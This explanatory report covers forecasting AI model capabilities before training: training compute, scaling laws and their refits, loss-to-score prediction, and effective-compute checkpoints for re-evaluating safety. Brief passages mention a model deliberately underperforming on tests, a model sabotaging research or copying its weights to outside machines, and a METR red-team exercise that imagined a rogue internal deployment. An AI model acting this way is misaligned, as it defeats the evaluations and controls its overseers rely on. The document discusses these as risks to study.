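# Forecasting AI capabilities before training, and effective-compute checkpoints for re-evaluation

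## What is known about an AI model before it is trained?

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. The developer chooses a design, sets the parameters to random values, and runs an automatic procedure called training, which repeatedly adjusts them as text passes through the model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable models this way, on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

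Before training starts, the developer knows how large the model will be, what text it will be trained on and how much computing the training will take. The developer finds out whether the model can write working software, or help a novice make a pathogen, by testing it after training. How much is still unknown about the model's abilities depends on the stage of the work.

### From plan to release

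The plan fixes an architecture (the arrangement of the parameters), a number of parameters, a body of text and a computing budget. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For current designs a rule of thumb gives the figure from the plan alone:

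training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter. For example, training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

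Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give figures for converting this number into hardware and money. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so the invented run would occupy 20,000 of them for about sixteen weeks. It would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below full speed. They estimate that renting the hardware for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments and assuming prices they acknowledge are optimistic. At that rate, the invented run would cost around $42 million, which gives developers a strong reason to get the estimate right beforehand.

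Outsiders usually know much less, because labs keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that he disclosed this because people had been overestimating the figure.

Before committing money to the main training run, the developer trains a series of much smaller models to compare designs and to settle questions such as how to divide compute between more parameters and more text. The developer judges these models by *pretraining loss*, a pretrained model's average error in predicting held-out text, which is text kept out of training. Strictly speaking, *training loss* is the same measure on the text the model learns from. At each token, the model assigns a probability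 to every possible next token, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss: a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it 90 percent would have a loss of about 0.11. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on, since some kinds of text are far more predictable than others. Two models' losses are therefore comparable only when measured on the same held-out set. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on one fixed dataset from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these results.

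Loss tends to fall in a regular way across trial runs as the models grow. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to such results that relates model size, data or compute to loss or another measure of performance. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that trial runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP end with losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 10%. If the pattern holds for three more tenfold increases, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will end with a loss of about 1.77. Real formulas have more terms, including a floor for the part of text that no model could predict, but the procedure is the same. So before the big run starts, the developer has a figure for its compute and an estimate of its final loss.

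The full run begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text. The developer can compare the loss with the expected curve from day to day, but abilities are much harder to track. The developer can test an intermediate model, a copy saved partway through training. But a model at this stage continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so a poor answer may only mean that it has not yet learned to answer questions. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of how its member companies test their models, the industry body Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark (a standardised test) might be uninformative for an early-stage model before fine-tuning. It suggests measuring log-perplexity separately on scientific or technical text as training proceeds, which gives an early and continuous signal, but acknowledges that extrapolating final capabilities from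 early snapshots is hard.

Loss is an awkward guide here because it is an average over all the held-out text, whereas a *downstream task* tests a specific ability, such as fixing a bug, answering an exam question or planning a laboratory procedure. A small fall in loss might come from better grammar, better recall of football results or better chemistry, and the average looks the same in each case. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from training compute to loss, from loss to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk. Before training, a developer can calculate the compute and extrapolate the loss, but decisions about safety mostly concern capabilities and risk.

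*Post-training* covers all the training that follows. Developers typically fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well. During post-training, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool, however, for forecasting how strong a model will be once pretraining is over.

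Post-training can add substantially to a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be equivalent to as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, but reinforcement learning has grown considerably since 2024, so that figure is a poor guide to current models. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on AI safety, wrote in early 2025 that the field did not yet understand how enhancements after pretraining would affect performance.

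Developers don't learn most of what they want to know about a model until they evaluate it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. If a model might be dangerous, testers look for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as the practical laboratory skills an amateur would need to make a biological weapon. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by having novices attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model's help. These tests are so expensive that developers may not be able to run them on every model.

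Even then, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, refused to answer, or deliberately underperformed. A score also depends on the prompts, tools and surrounding software used in the test, and better ones can improve the same model's performance a few months later.

Staff may already be using the model by this time, and internal use can go on for months before any release. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model was the strongest in use inside the company. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that it scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. The developer learns from internal use how the model handles real work, but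 the public learns about the model only if the company publishes information, as Anthropic did here.

Release opens the model to everyone else, who use it in ways that no test covered. It is also the step a developer can most easily reverse, by switching off access, provided the developer has not released the parameters.

### Why it matters to know earlier

METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that merely possessing powerful AI, or using it in-house, can put the public at risk. Testing a model shortly before release is therefore not early enough. Car makers can wait until shortly before sale to crash-test a car because an unsold prototype poses little danger to the public. METR instead compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before anyone puts them to use.

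Theft is the clearest case, because anyone who copies the file containing a model's parameters (its "weights") has the model. A developer can end misuse through public access by withdrawing the model from the public, and can end the risks of internal use by no longer using it internally. Stopping training does not end the risk of theft, because the file still exists and has to be guarded. METR therefore regards training as much less reversible than release.

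During internal use, an employee could exploit the model for private ends, or the model itself might pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines. Testing after weeks of internal use comes too late to prevent this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people with few resources mostly cannot misuse a model until it is widely released, but a capacity for autonomous action or deception could matter earlier, as could abilities that would make the weights worth stealing for a sophisticated adversary. METR has begun to study the problem by embedding a tester at Anthropic for three weeks. The tester's task was to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to get away with a rogue deployment within the company, as Wiblin describes in *Landmark new METR report*.

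Precautions also take time. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. To schedule work like this before a run, a developer needs some idea of how strong the next model will be, because by the time it has test results, the weights that need better security are already on its servers.

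The developer could delete the trained model, but by then it has paid for the run. On Heim and Koessler's figures, that means tens of millions of dollars in chips alone for a model near 10²⁶ FLOP. Deleting the model would also mean giving up months of work and perhaps a lead over competitors, and the model may be useful to the developer's own researchers even if it is never released. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of both companies feared their unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026) discusses this proposal in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. A waiting period would give testers time, but only after the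 model exists. A developer that foresees the problem before training can change its plans before it has invested much money or work.

### Forecasts and checkpoints

A *capability forecast* is a prediction, made before a model is trained, of how it will perform on downstream tasks. The developer gathers results from small or older models, fits a relation between their compute or loss and their test scores, and uses it to estimate the planned model's scores. If the estimate is near a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a policy or law requires more safeguards, the developer can strengthen its security first, plan a smaller model, or wait. METR urges labs to forecast what future models will be able to do and to avoid building any that their precautions could not handle. Lawmakers have relied on a cruder version of the same reasoning. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI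 Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws on advanced AI then in preparation in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that more pretraining was the path to more capable models.

Re-evaluation checkpoints require less foresight. The developer sets a step in advance, such as a fourfold rise in *effective compute* since the last full round of safety evaluations, and repeats the evaluations each time it reaches that step, whether in the middle of a run or with a new model. Effective compute is the training compute that an older reference method would need to reach the same performance. Suppose a company trained its last model with the reference method and 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses a better method to train a new model with the same amount of compute, and the reference method would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. The new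 model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its *efficiency multiplier* is 4, so the evaluations are due again even though the company used no more compute than it did for the last model.

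## How accurately can training loss be predicted?

A curve in compute alone, like the one that fell 10 percent with each tenfold increase, gives no guidance on how to divide the compute between parameters and text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supplied a formula with both in it, and most later work starts from theirs. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

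L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that come out of the fit.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21 percent, and doubling the text cuts the third by about 18 percent.

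To test their conclusions they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 14 percent. The floor accounts for about seven eighths of that loss.

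### From small models to a large one

To get constants for its own models, a developer trains a *ladder*, a series of increasingly large small-scale models that follow the same recipe. It then runs a computer search for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and observed losses using the Huber loss, an error measure that limits the influence of a few unusual runs. Because this kind of search can stop at constants that aren't the best fit, they started it from 4,500 different combinations and kept the best result. Finally, the developer puts the planned model's N and D into the fitted formula to predict its loss.

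The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Because OpenAI had already settled the recipe, it could use a simpler curve, L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute and c is the floor. It fitted the curve to models trained with the same methods on at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, without looking at any partial results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

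It is hard to say how close OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss was. OpenAI showed the result as a point on a chart, gave no figure for the error, and rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sat at 1. It also withheld the model's size and compute, so nobody outside the company could redo the fit. The prediction is one success from one company, for a model released in 2023. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the measured losses of some newer models, but the forecasts that outsiders can examine come mostly from open research.

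The closest open counterpart is Delphi, a ladder of language models that Will Held and the Marin Community published in 2026. Its 81 smaller runs used up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and its seven larger ones used up to 10²³, 333 times as much. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of the larger runs' loss. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, equivalent to misjudging the typical probability of the right token by about 2 percent. A plain fit of the Hoffmann formula to the 81 small runs was off by 0.149, eight times as much. A third method, which used a machine-learning model to correct the plain fit, reduced the average error to 0.009. However, this was a backtest, a check on models whose results are already known, and the method's error on the largest run was 0.032. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that Delphi's test scores were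 harder to forecast than its loss.

Scaling laws have also predicted loss accurately in particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small runs before training five larger models with up to 113 times the compute. All five models' losses were within 1 percent of the predictions, and the average error was 0.26 percent.

Predictions are less consistently accurate on other collections of runs. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a refit of the Chinchilla data using models of up to 4 billion parameters. A standard power law missed the loss of larger models by 1.34 percent on average, and a differently shaped curve missed by 0.79 percent, but the larger models were at most only about four times the size of those used in the fit. In *Skaling* (2026), the plain Hoffmann formula missed the loss of the runs furthest from the fitted ones by 2.5 to 15 percent,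 depending on the collection and on which runs were used in the fit. A revised formula, in which the size and data terms interact, usually did better, in one case cutting the error from 9.8 to 1.6 percent.

### The same runs, different constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the original fit. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they took 245 runs from a published chart, working out each loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. They dropped five outliers, repeated the fitting procedure and got

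L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to the invented 500-billion-parameter model, whose training on 20 trillion tokens would take about a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

| Model and constants | Floor | Limited parameters | Limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
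| Chinchilla, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Invented model, Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.690 | 0.043 | 0.077 | 1.81 |
| Invented model, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.041 | 0.028 | 1.89 |

The two predictions differ by less than 2 percent for Chinchilla, and the gap is twice as large for the larger model. There, the original constants give a loss slightly below the refit's floor, so no model of any size could reach that loss if the refit is right.

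Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which inflates the third term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The fitting code also averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search stopped too early. The original team confirmed this.

The error also affected practical advice. *Compute-optimal* training means choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. For a model like Chinchilla, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20. DeepMind had used about 20, based on two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), so small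 changes in the exponents matter a lot. In the refit, the two exponents are nearly equal, so the ratio hardly changes with compute. With the original constants, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the ratio by about half.

The slip also made the estimate look more precise than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute, and gave it an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455. They found this interval by refitting the formula to many random resamplings of their data, but each search for the best fit stopped almost where it started, so the results were nearly the same. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about fifty times wider, and calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the narrow one, when it had fewer than 500.

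An error of 1 or 2 percent in the predicted loss can mean a large error in effective compute, because most of the loss is a floor that training cannot reduce. Under the Besiroglu constants, beating Chinchilla's loss by 1 percent would take about twice the compute, with parameters and text growing together. For the invented model, the same improvement would take about six times the compute. At that scale, a 1 percent error in the loss forecast therefore corresponds to a larger change in effective compute than the fourfold increase that might trigger a new round of safety evaluations.

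Even with correct code, the same training runs can be fitted by curves that give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Hoffmann formula in the standard way to four published ladders, including the Chinchilla data, Llama 3 and Delphi. They then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this gap came from poor searching, since the standard fits were between 2 and 180 percent worse than the best possible. Better searching would not remove all of it, because on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

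Mlodozeniec and Frei do not say how likely these extremes are. The forecast for Delphi, one of the four ladders, did well at about the same distance, but its team could not have told from the small runs alone which of the many acceptable curves to trust.

### What breaks an extrapolation

So far we have assumed that the large run follows the same recipe as the ladder. But developers keep improving the recipe, and several common changes alter it enough that the constants fitted to the old recipe are wrong.

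A loss prediction depends on the mix of training text. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on computer code, the losses were below 1, whereas on web text they stayed above 2. The best split between parameters and tokens was much the same for both, but a loss predicted for one kind of text does not apply to the other. A developer who adds more code to the mix will see the average loss fall even if the model is no better at anything. Hoffmann and colleagues also limited their conclusion to models that see each piece of text once, so they did not test runs that repeat data.

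Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a new tokenizer's tokens are 20 percent longer on average, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 20 percent higher loss per token. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring loss per character.

The learning-rate schedule is a less obvious source of error and has caused more trouble. The learning rate sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters, and developers usually lower it during the run, which improves the final loss. An intermediate model has not yet had the full benefit, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose developer had planned to stop at that point. Jared Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for every model when they developed an influential scaling law in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues think this made short runs look worse than they were and contributed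 to some expensive advice about model size. For ten times the compute, the 2020 law recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. The developers of several of the largest models of the time followed the earlier advice and made their models much too big for the amount of text used to train them.

A new architecture needs its own series of small training runs, and even then an advantage seen in small models may shrink or disappear in larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues mention mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Early work suggested that their compute savings shrink as the models grow.

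Loss can also be hard to predict when the large model will be trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often give a small model far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. If every model on the ladder has 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise in step, the two terms shrink together, and the fit can barely separate them. This does little harm if the large model has the same ratio, but an overtrained model's loss depends on how much each term contributes. Delphi's good record is little evidence that such a model's loss can be predicted this way, since its recipe aims at compute-optimal training, as FriendliAI's *About Delphi* points out. Loss still falls predictably in overtrained models, so developers can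 address the problem by training the ladder at the ratio intended for the large model.

### How far small experiments carry

Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws from models under about 100 million parameters are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute this to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. Small models perform much worse when these settings are wrong. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, one appeared but extrapolated poorly, and an accurate one required 256. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the test model by 98 percent. The method of counting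 parameters, which researchers have long debated, made little difference.

Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. This helps developers, who can run hundreds of trials with tiny models but perhaps only one at full scale. It also suggests how a forecast could go wrong unnoticed. If the small models were badly tuned and the large one was not, the curve would start too high and have the wrong slope.

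Even with thorough tuning, Lourie and colleagues are wary of using tiny models to predict the exact loss of a large one, because extrapolation compounds small errors. They are more confident in using tiny models to choose between designs. They tested this on the question of where to place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a workable range. The field had taken years to settle that question, and the results from their small models supported the accepted answer. However, their method keeps the training data fixed, and their largest model was thousands of times smaller than the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model.

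## Does predicted loss reveal what a model will be able to do?

A developer with a good loss forecast can partly predict a model's abilities by looking at what earlier models with the same loss could do. In their paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by other researchers that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if their pretraining loss is equal, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer. There seem to be exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks. The bigger difficulty is that a new frontier model usually has a lower loss than any earlier model, so the developer has to extrapolate the relationship between loss and ability.

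### From compute to loss to score

The two-stage method uses two curves. The first shows how loss on a test with known answers changes with compute. To calculate this loss, the developer measures the probability each small model gives to the correct answers and averages the negative logarithms. It is like the pretraining loss, but measured on the test's answers instead of general text. It falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, so the developer can extend the curve to predict the planned model's loss.

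The second curve turns this task loss into a score. It is usually S-shaped, because weak models all score about as well as guessing and strong ones all approach full marks:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the climb, and k sets how steep the climb is. Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 100 percent, L₀ = 1.0 and k = 8. A model with a task loss of 1.5 scores 26 percent, one with 1.2 scores 38 percent, and one with 0.8 scores 87 percent. At the midpoint, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about 7 points. At a loss of 1.5 or 0.5, the same error shifts it by less than 1 point.

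*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for Llama 3. The flagship had 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a line relating their compute to their loss on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. To fit the S-curve, it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so supplied data for the upper part of its rise. The flagship used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small model, yet the forecast only slightly underestimated its score.

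This is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. GPT-4 had scored 96 percent on ARC Challenge the year before, so the flagship was likely to land near the top of the curve, where errors in the predicted loss have little effect on the predicted score. The S-curve also combined models with different training data and tokenizers. This could have thrown off the forecast, since the relation between loss and score can change with the data, but the forecast was still accurate. Meta showed the result for only this benchmark.

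### From compute straight to score

A developer can also predict scores directly from compute, without using loss. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power law in compute. It fitted this curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, extrapolated it to GPT-4, and registered its predictions before training finished.

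OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The problems OpenAI excluded matter more than that miss. OpenAI could not estimate a pass rate for a problem that a model never solved, so it kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given enough attempts. The forecast therefore estimated how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve, and did not cover anything that only GPT-4 could do.

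OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance was hard to predict. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome went against them. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the curve would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

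The most thorough test of the direct method comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed the law

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute, A and α are constants for each benchmark, and Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and full marks as 1. Suppose small runs give Q = 30 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and 45 percent at 10²¹. The left side falls from 1.20 to 0.80, or by about a third. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase, Q will be 59 percent at 10²² FLOP and 70 percent at 10²³.

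Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the direct law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. When they compared methods, the direct law's average relative error was 2.0 percent, against 6.4 and 6.7 percent for two versions of the two-stage method. (A relative error of 2 percent on a score of 60 is 1.2 points.) The error varied by benchmark. It was 0.6 percent on SciQ (science questions), 9.7 percent on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and 13.4 percent on LBPP (programming).

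They blame the two-stage method's poor results on compounding errors, since an error in the predicted loss carries into the second curve, which adds its own. That is plausible, and the invented test above shows how far a small error in loss can throw off the prediction where the curve is steep. But their two-stage fits used only small models, whereas Meta could use Llama 2 to fit the upper part of its curve, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better for a developer with a stock of older models.

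Both methods predict the score a typical model will reach. For safety, it may be more useful to know the best score anyone could get from a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this upper boundary from many existing models, partly because models with similar compute score differently depending on their post-training.

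### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called *emergent abilities*, which small models lack and larger ones have. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts one of their examples, in which small models appeared unable to do a modular arithmetic task, but accuracy suddenly began to rise once training compute passed 10²² FLOP.

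When scores are all near zero, a forecaster can infer almost nothing from them about where they will start to rise or how steeply. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 percent.

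Researchers disagree about how real the jumps are. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many of them result from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, will produce a correct answer 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy per token, that rises to 11 percent, and at 95 percent, to 60 percent. Steady improvement per token therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. On this view, a smoother measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, would show no jump.

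Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried such a measure on two standard benchmarks and still saw sudden gains. They also point out that in many practical settings, people care about an all-or-nothing result. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run. I think this dispute matters less than its fame suggests, at least for forecasting.

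Even where a smooth measure exists, the developer still has to convert it into the score that matters, and that conversion follows the same S-curve.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces a further problem with multiple-choice tests question by question. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option more probability than any other option, so the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong option 1 percent, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. If a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent, its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

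They measured how common this weakening is across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When they measured that probability as a share of the total given to the listed options, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, a smoother measure that also takes the wrong options into account, did not restore it. To predict scores on such a test well, a forecaster would need to know how the probability of the wrong answers changes with scale, which the usual scaling laws leave out.

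### Why the recent results disagree

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the score was a linear function of suitably transformed loss. The fit was close for 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

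The trends were also sensitive to experimental details. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's models and followed a clean curve in another's, although both groups used some of the same training data. Their setups differed in details such as the number of answer options.

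Less than a year later, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. Their method, NeuNeu, replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. The network takes in a model's past scores and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens, which preserve detail that an average loss hides. Across 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic (S-shaped) laws, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the true future loss.

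NeuNeu, however, uses the first 20 percent of a training run to predict the other 80 percent. Its predictions could warn a developer during a run, but they cannot inform the decision to start one. Much of its advantage seems to come from using the benchmark scores themselves. A version given no losses still beat the logistic law on nine of the ten benchmarks for which Hu and colleagues list results.

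Most of this work uses tests with short or multiple-choice answers. Helping with a cyberattack requires a model to write its own response, so results on open-ended tasks are more relevant. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied maths problems that a model must solve in its own words. They scored models by *pass-at-k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so repeated attempts reveal abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

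They backtested their laws on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Forecasts from compute were reliable only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, or about a thirtieth for k = 10,000. The laws are also closely tied to the training recipe. One fit implies that no amount of compute would lift the pass rate for single attempts at GSM8K above about 14 percent, but GPT-4 had scored 92 percent two years earlier, with different training data that included some of GSM8K's practice problems.

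| Forecast | Largest model tested | Distance extrapolated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | Size undisclosed | 1,000 times the compute | Close for five of six groups of problems, hardest 15 excluded |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 405 billion parameters | 3,800 times | Slight underestimate on one benchmark |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion | Up to 6.7 times | Average relative error of 2.0 percent |
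| Schaeffer and colleagues | 12 billion | Various | Reliable up to about 100 times |
| Hu and colleagues | 12 billion | Last 80 percent of a run | Mean error of 1.99 points |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable only if a straight line fitted it, so they classed an S-shaped climb as a failure, even though the two-stage method predicts that shape. Their 46 tasks included many on which small models barely beat guessing. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and left out of the fit any run that scored within 5 points of guessing, so their law describes how a score rises only after it has started to rise.

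Prediction is also harder over larger increases in scale. Almost any smooth curve can predict well across a 6.7-fold increase, but far fewer can across a 1,000-fold increase. In the successful long-range predictions, OpenAI made the task easier for GPT-4 by choosing problems that small models could sometimes solve, and Meta did so for Llama 3 by using existing larger models in the second stage of its prediction.

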